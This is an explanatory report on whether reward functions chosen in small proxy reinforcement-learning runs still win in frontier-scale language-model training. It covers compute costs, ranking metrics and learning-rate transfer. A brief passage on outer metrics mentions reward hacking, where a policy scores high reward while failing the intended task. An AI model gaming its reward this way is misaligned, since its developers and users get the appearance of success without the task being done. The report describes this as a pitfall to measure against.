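# Whether reward choices found in small proxy runs transfer to frontier-scale language-model training

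## What does it mean for a reward choice to transfer?

A large language model learns in two broad phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, developers turn that predictor into an assistant or agent, and much of this work now uses reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule called the reward gives each attempt a number, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

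Developers usually have several plausible scoring rules to choose from, and a full-size training run for each would cost too much. They instead try each rule on a smaller model, or for fewer steps, and use the winner in the full-size run. Each of these trials is a proxy run, the full-size run is the target run, and each reward function or training environment being compared is a reward candidate. This practice makes sense only if the winner in the proxy runs is also a good choice for the target run, which researchers have checked more often for training data and algorithms than for rewards.

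### One step of training

RL researchers call the model under training the policy, because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. A training step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the policy produces a group of rollouts, that is, complete outputs; a rollout may be a worked solution to a math problem or a long session of editing code and running tests. The reward turns each rollout into a number. The program then subtracts the group's average, and what remains is the rollout's advantage:

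Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of rollouts in the group and rᵢ is the reward of rollout i. Finally, the program changes the parameters to make the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with five answers to one math problem, three right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The average is 0.6, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.4 and each wrong one −0.6. As the online textbook *RLHF Book* explains, the model moves toward the answers marked correct and away from the rest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The older standard method trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate a rollout's expected score.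 GRPO uses the group average instead.

Only reward differences within a group matter, so adding ten points to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. If all the rollouts fail, or all pass, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, which is why *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) filters out such groups. A reward therefore helps a policy only to the extent that it gives different scores to the rollouts that policy produces. Small and large models produce different rollouts, so a reward could work well for one and badly for the other.

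The original GRPO formula also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the gaps between rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups with rewards {0, 0.5, 1} and {0.45, 0.5, 0.55}. The gaps in the first group are ten times those in the second, but the division makes the advantages nearly identical. *Rufus-Air* (2026) calculates that a single success among 16 rollouts receives an advantage of +3.75 whether it beat the others by a full point or by 0.1 of partial credit. Both teams subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

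How much this matters seems to depend on the reward. A diagnostic run for *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* changed only the normalization, keeping a finely graded reward fixed, and training improved faster without the division. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, also varied the algorithm, but on math problems with checkable answers, and saw little difference. These results are compatible because the gap between a right and a wrong answer is always the same size, so the division removes less information about the size of gaps. A reward candidate can therefore look better or worse because of one line in the training algorithm, and a proxy run should share that line with the target run.

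### What there is to choose

The simplest reward is an exact-match check, which gives 1 if the final answer agrees with a reference and 0 otherwise. This reward is verifiable, meaning that a program computes it without a learned model. A test suite for code is another example. Developers still have to decide how to handle partial credit when they use verifiable rewards. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares two rewards for tasks with two constraints, one that gives 0.5 for each constraint the output meets and one that gives 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. Which works better depends on what the model could already do when RL began.

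When no program can check the answer, developers can train a reward model, usually by fitting a network to human judgments about which of two answers is better, or they can have a language model grade answers against a checklist. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses a checklist of weighted criteria, and its judge sees the source passage for each question while the policy does not. Developers can reward only the outcome or every step of the reasoning, and the DeepSeek team tried both. They can also base the reward on comparisons between rollouts, as Xiaomi does with a grader that distinguishes better from worse among solutions that all pass the tests. Developers often add further terms, such as a penalty for long answers, and must choose a weight for each.

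An RL environment is a set of tasks together with the program or judge that scores attempts at them, so choosing which environments to mix, and in what proportions, is also a reward choice. Xiaomi's mix covers coding, general workflows, visual tasks and cybersecurity.

The Qwen team faced a choice of this kind in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). They were training a model to predict what a terminal, website or other environment would return after an agent's action, and they compared three rewards:

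- a judge's marks on five qualities of the prediction, combined with a rule-based check at 9 to 1;
- a judge's verdict on whether the new prediction or one from the policy's initial checkpoint was closer to the real response;
- a judge's verdict on whether the prediction could plausibly have come from a real environment.

The five-part rubric with its rule check trained stably. The pairwise comparison improved slowly because the judge's preference was inconsistent when both predictions were plausible. The plausibility question barely worked because the judge too often rejected correct predictions. This comparison varied the reward itself, which most of the scaling literature does not do.

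### How a proxy run differs from a target run

Small and large runs can differ in at least six ways: the number of parameters, the pretraining, the number of RL steps, the length of rollouts, the batch size and the mix of tasks. The table compares the standard experimental setup of Khatri and colleagues with Xiaomi's training of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

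| | Khatri and colleagues, standard setup | *MiMo-V2.6*, Pro model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 1.02 trillion (42 billion active) |
| Prompts per step | 48 | 1,568 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 16 | 16 |
| Tokens per rollout | at most 16,384, prompt included | roughly 110,000 to 150,000 |
| Tasks | math | code, general, visual, cybersecurity |

Multiplying out the rows gives at least 200 times as many tokens per step for the Xiaomi run as for the other. But Khatri and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps in one run. That run could count as a proxy in model size, because the model is small, and as a target in run length, because the run is very long.

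A larger model is not always pretrained on more data. Xiaomi pretrained Flash, the smaller model in the family at 310 billion parameters, on 48 trillion tokens, and the larger Pro on 30 trillion. A developer who tested rewards on Flash and then used the winner on Pro would change both the model's size and the amount of pretraining. If the rewards ranked differently on Pro, the developer could not tell which change was responsible.

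A claim that a reward "transfers to scale" is incomplete unless it specifies which quantity was scaled. Total compute is not specific enough, because the same budget can be divided in different ways. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) expresses the number of rollouts in a run as prompts per step, times rollouts per prompt, times the number of updates. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes rollout length and parameter count in the same allocation problem. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), a model with 32 billion parameters initially outperformed one with 72 billion at equal compute, because the smaller model needed less compute per step and so completed more training steps.

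### Why rewards need an outer metric

If one run ends with an average reward of 19 and another with 0.7, those numbers don't show which model is better. In the Qwen comparison, the rubric reward ranges from 5 to 25, while the two alternatives are either 0 or 1. Rescaling them to a common range would not help, because they measure different things. The pairwise reward compares the policy with its own starting point, so it should average about one half at the start of training, however good or bad the model is. A lenient judge gives high scores to mediocre work. A policy can also earn high reward while failing the task the reward was meant to measure (reward hacking), in which case the run with the best reward curve may produce the worst model.

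The comparison therefore needs an outer metric, a common measure, separate from the rewards, that developers apply to every policy they have trained. The idea predates RL on language models. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which used a language model to write reward code for simulated robots, adopted a definition that Singh and colleagues had published in 2010. Under that definition, a reward design problem has four parts: a world, a set of possible reward functions, a learning algorithm that turns a reward into a policy, and a fitness function F that scores any policy. The designer looks for the reward whose policy gets the highest F. In one of *Eureka*'s examples, the reward for a robot hand is 0.5 times a rotation term plus 0.3 times a distance term minus 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast. On the benchmark's two-handed tasks, F only records whether the robot succeeded.

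For language models, F is often the pass rate on problems kept out of training, meaning the share of rollouts that succeed. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 math prompts and sampled 16 rollouts on each every 100 steps. *Rufus-Air* reports a search agent's training reward alongside its pass rate on 200 held-out prompts, and the two rose together over 40 steps. This is the hoped-for result, though 40 steps gave them little time to diverge.

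An outer metric should also be independent of all the candidate rewards. The Qwen team built a benchmark that scores predictions on the same five qualities as their rubric reward, so using it to rank the three Qwen rewards would favor the rubric.

### Rank correlation and selection regret

With an outer metric in place, every candidate has two scores, one after its proxy run and one after its target run. Rank transfer is the degree to which the two orders match. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

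ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of candidates and dᵢ is the difference between candidate i's two ranks. The value is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. (The formula assumes that no two candidates tie.) *Signal and Noise* (2025), a work on the evaluation of language models, uses a measure that is easier to read, decision accuracy: the share of pairs of candidates (there, pretraining datasets) that come out in the same order at small and at large scale.

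But a developer uses only the winning candidate, not the whole ranking. Selection regret measures how far the proxy winner's target score falls below that of the truly best candidate. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of measure. It compares pretraining data rather than rewards, but the definitions carry over. Its version of regret also allows for a shortlist, where a team retrains the top few proxy candidates at full scale and keeps the best. The paper scores each candidate at target scale with hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) tuned for that candidate, on the grounds that developers tune them before a real run anyway. The same argument seems right for rewards, since a finely graded reward may well need a different learning rate from a pass/fail one.

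Here is an invented example with four rewards.

| Reward | Proxy score | Proxy rank | Target score | Target rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | 70 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 38 | 2 | 74 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 35 | 3 | 73 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 30 | 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. A ranks first in the proxy runs and scores 70 in its target run. B would have scored 74, so the regret is 4 points. The regret would have been zero if the team had run both A and B at full scale.

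Whether a 4-point gap is acceptable depends on the developer's tolerance. The near-optimal set contains all candidates whose target score is within a stated tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 5 points, the set contains A, B and C, so A was a good enough choice even though the proxy runs ranked the candidates in the wrong order. With a tolerance of 2 points, the set contains only B and C, so relying on the proxy runs led the team to a bad choice. In both cases, the team used the proxy runs to avoid D, which would have lost 14 points.

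A correlation over so few candidates is also weak evidence. Of the 24 possible orders of four rewards, 9 give a correlation of 0.4 or higher, so a random order would do as well more than a third of the time. If two runs with the same reward typically differ by a point or so, the order of B and C is also due to chance.

### Three claims under one word

A claim that a reward choice transferred can mean that the same reward won in the target run, that the whole ranking held, or that the gain was as large in the target run as in the proxy run. A result can meet one of these criteria and fail another. If the proxy scores in the invented example stayed the same but the target scores were 74, 60, 70 and 73, reward A would still win and the regret would be zero, but the correlation would be only 0.2, lower than before. If the target scores were instead 70, 69.5, 69 and 68.5, the ranking would be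 perfect, but A's lead over D would shrink from 10 points to 1.5, so the choice of reward would hardly matter.

The claim a developer needs depends on the decision. A developer launching one run with one reward needs the proxy winner to be the best candidate at full scale, or close to it. A developer drawing up a shortlist needs the upper part of the ranking to be roughly right. The size of the gain matters when a reward takes a lot of compute. Xiaomi's grader took 12.7% of the compute in the Pro run, and an improvement seen in proxy runs justifies using that much only if most of the improvement remains at full scale. This is the most demanding of the three claims, because anyone who could predict the gains accurately would also know the ranking and the winner.

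A high correlation does not guarantee that the proxy runs pick the right winner. Wang and colleagues compared 23 data recipes. If the best two of 23 candidates swap ranks between proxy and target and the others keep theirs, the proxy runs pick the wrong winner even though ρ is 0.999.

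## What does it cost to compare rewards at small and at full scale?

The cost of training a policy on every candidate reward at full scale depends on the model's size, the number and length of its rollouts, and the number of runs needed for a fair comparison.

### The compute of one run

Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), that is, single additions or multiplications. To generate a token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP. Training on that token costs about 6N. Of this, 2N goes to another forward pass through the network and 4N to the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters. If the program trains on every token that the policy generates, a run costs

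C ≈ (2N + 6N) × R × L × S = 8NRLS

where R is the number of rollouts per step, L their average length in tokens and S the number of steps. The same count of 8N per token appears in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026). Some algorithms also run a frozen reference model over every rollout, to keep the policy from drifting too far from it, which brings the figure to 10N in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). It rises to 12N if the program also recomputes the old policy's probabilities in a separate pass, according to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026).

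The standard setup of Khatri and colleagues has 8 billion parameters and 768 rollouts per step. If rollouts average 10,000 tokens, one step takes 8 × (8 × 10⁹) × 768 × 10,000, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A model with 50 billion active parameters and rollouts of 30,000 tokens needs 6.25 × 3 = 18.75 times as much, about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per step. If the larger run also lasts five times as many steps, it takes about 94 times as much compute in total.

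Developers pay for GPU-hours (one graphics processor for one hour) rather than FLOP, and the conversion depends on utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800 chip, with a utilization of 5 to 20% for RL and 15 to 35% for pretraining. At 10% utilization, the small step above takes 1.4 GPU-hours and the large one takes 26. Their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1 to 10%, and at 1% both steps would take ten times as many GPU-hours. If a proxy run and a target run have similar utilization, the ratio of their costs is therefore easier to estimate than either cost.

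### What the formula leaves out

The 8N rule counts only computation that uses the model's parameters. The attention layers also compare each token with earlier ones, and this work grows with the length of the rollout. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) gives a formula in which attention compute per token is proportional to 1 + g + L/h, where L is the rollout length in tokens, h is the width of the model's internal vectors, and g is a fraction no larger than 1. The 8N rule omits L/h. For a width of 4,096, L/h is 2.4 at 10,000 tokens and 7.3 at 30,000, so the rule underestimates compute most for long rollouts.

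Assuming that a run trains on every generated token is also a simplification. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter agent, the program drops groups with tied rewards, as Xiaomi's does. Generation accounted for 89% of the FLOP in its baseline run, compared with 25% under the 8N rule, although that share is also raised by counting text the model read as generated tokens. Dropping tied groups complicates a comparison of rewards, because the reward determines which groups tie. A pass/fail reward will usually produce more ties than a finely graded one, and a penalty on length will shorten the rollouts. Runs with different rewards can therefore use different amounts of compute for the same number of training steps, so a team has to decide whether to hold steps or compute equal.

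The amount of compute needed for the reward itself varies greatly. In the first RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), computing the reward took 0.003 hours over 150 steps, which is negligible next to what Xiaomi's grader used.

FLOP counts also leave out the time processors spend waiting. In the second stage of CantoneseLLM v2, the larger of two models produced about 3,700 tokens per rollout on average, but some rollouts reached the limit of 16,384, and these took up most of the clock time. A median step lasted 889 seconds, of which generation took 770. Generation can thus take up most of the GPU-hours even where it accounts for a minority of the FLOP.

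### What published runs have cost

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives unusually detailed training costs for a large model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which learned by RL without first imitating worked examples, on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 itself took another 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, took 5,000. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, these steps cost $202,000, $82,000 and $10,000.

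These amounts are small compared with pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining the underlying model. R1-Zero used about 3.8% as many, and the three items together used 5.5%. The total excludes earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

Academic and smaller open projects work with much lower budgets. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that one RL run on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters took 240 to 288 GPU-hours, and that each ablation (a run that changes or removes one part of the method) took about the same. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites 3,800 GPU-hours, or about $4,500, for DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

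| RL run | Parameters | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 660 billion | 101,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 660 billion | 41,000 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 3,800 |
| CantoneseLLM v2, second stage of the larger model | 30 billion | 1,223 |
| *Context-Aware RL*, one run | 7 to 8 billion | 240 to 288 |

The last column is only a rough comparison because the projects used different chips, but R1-Zero used about 350 times as many GPU-hours as one run in the bottom row.

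RL's share of total GPU-hours also varies between projects. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for its released 40-step RL run and about 25,000 for the main phase of continued pretraining. CantoneseLLM v2 had far less continued pretraining, and its RL took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for all other stages combined.

Published totals also tend to leave out the search for good settings, which matters most here. The ledger for the Indic model excludes ablations, retries and discarded runs. The CantoneseLLM team did count its failed attempts, which raised its RL compute by 46%, to 2,472 GPU-hours. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model with 32 billion parameters, reports that each stage of post-training was run several times to find good learning rates and other settings, because the theory for RL is less developed. Post-training took about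 nine days in all, and evaluating checkpoints used a larger share of the compute than it had in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

There appears to be no public estimate of the RL compute behind any closed frontier model released in 2026. Older evidence points to rapid growth. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar jump from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. But Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, considers the data on RL scaling thin.

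Somewhat more is known about spending on experiments in general. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending in stock-market filings, are 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models the companies never released and other research. The share spent on comparing rewards is not public.

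### Reward search as two nested loops

A search for a good reward has two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy on a single reward candidate. The outer loop scores that policy on the outer metric and uses the scores to choose or write the next candidates. The inner loop uses nearly all the compute, because every candidate needs its own RL run.

Ma and colleagues set the pattern for later searches with *Eureka*. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the inner loop trained a policy on each one that ran without errors. GPT-4 then received the round's best reward function and a summary of how its components and the outer metric had changed during training, which it used to write the next 16. For each environment, the team ran five independent searches of five rounds each, producing 400 candidate reward functions (16 × 5 × 5).

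Ma and colleagues could do 400 training runs because their simulator speeds up policy learning by up to 1,000 times. The same search on a large language model would take about 40 million GPU-hours if each run used as much compute as R1-Zero, fifteen times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took.

Later systems changed the outer loop but not the basic amount of compute it needs. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trains robots on 16 new candidate rewards per round, but it keeps the five best found so far and builds new ones from those, so that one bad round does not set the search back. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which searches for language-model rewards, measures the compute for its basic method as candidates per round times the number of rounds.

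A search can also save compute by giving most candidate rewards less than a full training run. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that move through crowds. It first checks whether a candidate reward ranks recorded trajectories in the same order as a simple rule, which puts success above progress and progress above collision. This check requires no training and takes minutes per generation of candidates. The next stage trains small policies from scratch on the evolved rewards, and only the last stage trains full policies, for a few rounds.

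The reward chosen by the staged search produced a success rate of 93.2% in the harder version of the task, against 86.7% for a reward from *Eureka*. So a staged search can find a good reward. It is harder to establish whether the early stages kept the best candidate, because a candidate rejected early never gets the full training run that could show the rejection was a mistake.

### The arithmetic of a staged search

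Suppose a team has 64 rewards and wants three runs of each, at 100,000 GPU-hours per run. That is about the cost of R1-Zero, and also of the longest run by Khatri and colleagues. The whole comparison takes

64 × 3 × 100,000 = 19.2 million GPU-hours,

about seven times the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 it costs $38 million, and at $2.49, which *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* gives as a rental price for Nvidia's H100 in April 2026, it costs $48 million.

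Now suppose the team runs the same 192 trials at 1,000 GPU-hours each and then trains the three best rewards once more, at 16,000 GPU-hours each:

192 × 1,000 + 3 × 16,000 = 240,000 GPU-hours.

This is 1.25% of the full comparison. The team still has to do the target run, which the full comparison would already have included. Adding that run brings the total to 340,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8% of the full comparison.

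The gap between 1,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours is realistic for the two setups at the start of this section. At 10% utilization, 1,000 GPU-hours are enough for about 720 steps with the 8-billion-parameter model, and 100,000 are enough for about 3,900 steps with the larger one. The proxy runs in this plan therefore use a smaller model, shorter rollouts and fewer steps, and the plan saves compute only if the ranking of rewards stays the same under all three changes.

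The first round of screening uses four-fifths of the staged budget, so making it more thorough adds a lot to the total. If the team tried four learning rates for each reward, to avoid rejecting one only because the default rate did not suit it, the screening would use 768,000 GPU-hours instead of 192,000, which is still only 4% of the full comparison.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Two runs with the same reward end with different scores, because the policy samples its rollouts at random and the program shuffles the prompts. The number that fixes these random choices is called a seed. Let σ be the standard deviation of the final score across seeds, and δ the true difference between two rewards. Suppose a team accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists (a two-sided test) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula for the number of runs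 per reward is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

If the rewards differ by one standard deviation (σ), the team needs about 16 runs of each. If they differ by half that, it needs 63 of each. With three runs per reward, the team can reliably detect only differences of about 2.3σ or more, and the real threshold is somewhat higher because the team also has to estimate σ from those runs.

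Results from *R2E* illustrate the problem. On a task with a simulated robot hand, Chang and colleagues report an average score of 8.96 for their method and 8.16 for the next best, with standard deviations of 1.42 and 1.66. By the formula above, it would take about 60 runs of each to confirm a gap of that size, and they re-evaluated their final reward on five seeds. (The gaps on some of their other tasks are much clearer.)

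Applying the same standard to the 64 rewards would take 1,024 proxy runs, or about a million GPU-hours. That is only about 5% of the full-scale comparison, but most teams would probably rather spend the money on longer runs or larger models.

Screening many candidates also makes the winner look better than it is. If all 64 rewards were equally good and the team ran each of them once, the top score would still be about 2.3σ above the average, because the largest of 64 random draws tends to lie that far out. Averaging three seeds per reward reduces this to about 1.4σ. A team that compared the winner's screening score with the average, or with its existing reward, would report an improvement that does not exist.

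The remedy is to train again with the winning reward, using new seeds, and judge it only by those runs. Ma and colleagues trained with each final reward five times. They scored each run by the best of its ten checkpoints, so luck could still raise the scores somewhat, but they did the same for every method they compared.

Retraining corrects the estimate of the winner's quality, but it can't bring back a better reward that the team rejected because of an unlucky run. That loss depends on how much the candidates' true quality varies. Suppose true quality has the same standard deviation σ as the scores do across seeds, and both are normally distributed. Among 64 candidates, the winner of a single-seed screening is then on average 0.7σ worse than the best one. With three seeds per candidate, the average gap is 0.3σ. This selection regret comes from noise alone and would remain even if proxy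 and target rankings agreed perfectly.

This is one argument for training several finalists rather than only the winner. But in the staged plan above, each of the three finalists gets only one longer run, so chance may well determine which one comes out ahead. Running three seeds for each would add 96,000 GPU-hours.

### Successive halving

The staged plan cuts 64 rewards to three in one step. Successive halving, a standard method for tuning the settings of machine-learning systems, uses many smaller cuts. The team trains every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest until each has used twice as much compute, and repeats. Here is a schedule for 64 rewards with one seed each.

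| Round | Rewards in training | GPU-hours per reward so far | GPU-hours spent in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| 2 | 32 | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 16 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| 6 | 2 | 32,000 | 32,000 |

The total is 224,000 GPU-hours, slightly less than the staged plan, and the last two rewards get twice as much training as that plan's finalists. The early cuts are based on a single seed, though a reward near the top has to be quite unlucky to fall into the bottom half. The schedule also assumes that a run can resume where it stopped, which works if the rounds differ only in length. A team that moves to a larger model between rounds has to restart training for every surviving reward.

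The method fails when training curves cross. Suppose a reward with partial credit scores 40 after 1,000 GPU-hours and levels off at 50, while a pass/fail reward scores 34 after 1,000 GPU-hours but would reach 60 after 100,000. The partial-credit reward could plausibly start faster because it distinguishes between failed attempts, so the policy can learn from them while full successes are still rare. If at least 32 of the 64 rewards score above 34 in the first round, the team drops the pass/fail reward without learning that it would have reached 60. If the partial-credit reward then wins, the regret is at least 10 points.

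Khatri and colleagues found such crossings when they compared training algorithms with the reward held fixed. Some methods that looked better at small budgets fell behind at large ones. The logic of halving is the same for algorithms and rewards, but this result doesn't show how often the curves of different rewards cross.

Extra seeds don't help when the curves cross. The pass/fail reward is behind after 1,000 GPU-hours, and extra seeds would only make the team more certain of that by reducing the noise in each score. A longer first round would help if the curves cross early enough, but it quickly uses up the compute savings. Training all 64 rewards for 4,000 GPU-hours before the first cut would take 256,000 GPU-hours, more than the entire schedule in the table.

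## Is choosing a reward like tuning a learning rate on a small model?

Choosing a reward has more in common with choosing pretraining data than with tuning a learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers already tune the learning rate on small models and carry it over to large ones. Researchers have a theory of when that choice transfers, and they have tested it on models with billions of parameters. But small changes in the training setup can reverse a small-model comparison of pretraining data, so developers have less reason to trust a small-model comparison of rewards.

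### How the best learning rate can stay the same

The best learning rate normally depends on a network's width, the number of values each layer passes to the next. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows this with image classifiers between 256 and 8,192 units wide. The best rate changed about tenfold over that range, and the rate that suited the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest.

The cause is the arithmetic of a single layer. Each output of a hidden layer of width n is a sum of n products:

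hᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ

At the start of training the weights W are random, so positive and negative products largely cancel and the sum of n products grows only as √n. Drawing the weights with a variance of 1/n offsets that growth. During training, the update to each weight depends on the input that the weight multiplies, so the n changes tend to add up instead of cancelling. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves every weight by about the learning rate η whatever the size of the gradient, so one step changes the output by something like ηn. At the same learning rate, the output of a layer 16 times as wide therefore changes about 16 times as much.

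Maximal update parametrization (muP) corrects for this by dividing the learning rate of hidden layers by the width. A rate of 0.008 at width 256 becomes 0.0005 at width 4,096, and a step then changes the layer's output by about the same amount in both networks. Lowering the rate for the whole network would not work. The embedding layer looks up a vector for each token and doesn't sum over n inputs, so its updates don't grow with width, and a lower rate would leave it barely trained. muP therefore has separate rules for each type of layer:

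| Layer | Initial variance under muP | Adam learning rate under muP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | constant | constant |
| Hidden | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |
| Output | proportional to 1/n² | proportional to 1/n |

A simpler problem shows why the best setting then stops changing. Suppose we choose a factor c to give c(x₁ + … + xₙ) a fixed spread, where the x's are independent random numbers with variance 1. The best c shrinks as n grows, but if we write c as α/√n, the best α is nearly the same for every large n. Under muP, the base learning rate corresponds to α. Transfer means the best base rate approaches a fixed positive value as the network gets wider, so the best rate at a moderate width is close to the best at a much larger one. The original argument for this was heuristic. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives a formal proof, but only for linear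 networks, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026).

Tuning a learning rate on a small model is useful only because, as models get larger, the best rate stops changing long before performance stops improving. If performance levelled off as early, nobody would need to train the large model. *Tensor Programs V* calls this difference a theoretical puzzle and leaves open where else we should expect it.

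### The original demonstrations

The first large test used BERT, an early language model. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters and used the best one to train BERT-large, which has 350 million. The search took about as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once. BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 under the previous settings. Training diverged when the researchers copied settings from the small model without muP.

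They then tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The tuning used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. The settings may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison run used a different form of attention by mistake, and the muP model trained at higher numerical precision after it kept diverging at the lower one.

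According to a footnote in the paper, tuned settings can work for a whole family of model sizes but possibly not for different data or tasks. This caveat applies to rewards because a new reward changes the task.

### What later work corrected

muP assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs much more closely than the weights themselves do, by a factor that grows as √n. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this factor while pretraining Llama-type models. It soon fell to about 1 at every width. From that point, wide and narrow layers need updates of the same size relative to their weights, but muP continues to prescribe smaller ones for the wide layers.

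Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can make up the difference. Over a long run, the relative size of updates settles in proportion to √(ηλ), where λ is the weight-decay coefficient. If muP divides η by 16 and a team leaves λ alone, the relative update falls to a quarter. If the team also multiplies λ by 16, the relative update stays the same, and the learning rate transfers well. By this account, muP's scaling mostly makes the start of training gentler. *Tensor Programs V* listed weight decay among the settings that don't transfer, because it treated weight decay as a way to prevent overfitting.

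Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested which part of muP produces its benefit. They trained models with all 16 combinations of four differences between muP and a standard setup in which every layer's learning rate falls as 1/n. Nearly all the benefit came from the embedding layer's higher learning rate. With that change alone, the standard setup transferred about as well as muP.

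Run length matters too. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted a formula to many small runs:

best rate = 38.46 × N^(−0.222) × D^(−0.351)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Under this formula, a model ten times as large needs a rate 40% lower, and a run ten times as long needs a rate 55% lower. The team then pretrained mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each. The fitted rate gave better benchmark results than muP transfer at both sizes, even though the team had extended muP to account for depth, weight decay and run length. Separate rates for different parts of the network gained almost nothing, which is hard to square with Kalra and Barkeshli's result, although the two teams trained different architectures.

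Other tests also found that transfer is most reliable across width. In *u-μP* (2024), which presents a variant of the method, the best learning rate drifted slightly with the number of steps and more with depth. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), muP worked for wider image classifiers but not for a much deeper one. A proxy run in RL may differ from its target in depth, pretraining, rollout length and number of steps at once, so even the learning rate would be hard to transfer.

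### Learning-rate transfer in RL

There seems to be no published test of muP's width transfer in RL post-training. Post-training starts from a pretrained model, which is one reason to doubt that the transfer would carry over unchanged. muP's assumptions hold best at random initialization, and Kosson and colleagues found that they fail soon afterwards, so they have probably failed before RL begins.

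The closest evidence comes from *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tunes a proxy model and transfers the settings to a larger target. The weight on the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model, transferred better than the learning rate or the clip ratio, which limits how far one update can change the policy. But the KL weight also had less effect on performance, and a setting that hardly matters will always appear to transfer because almost any value is near-optimal. The learning rate had the most effect and was among the settings that transferred worst. Similarly, if candidate rewards barely differ, the choice between them could transfer easily but make little difference to the larger model.

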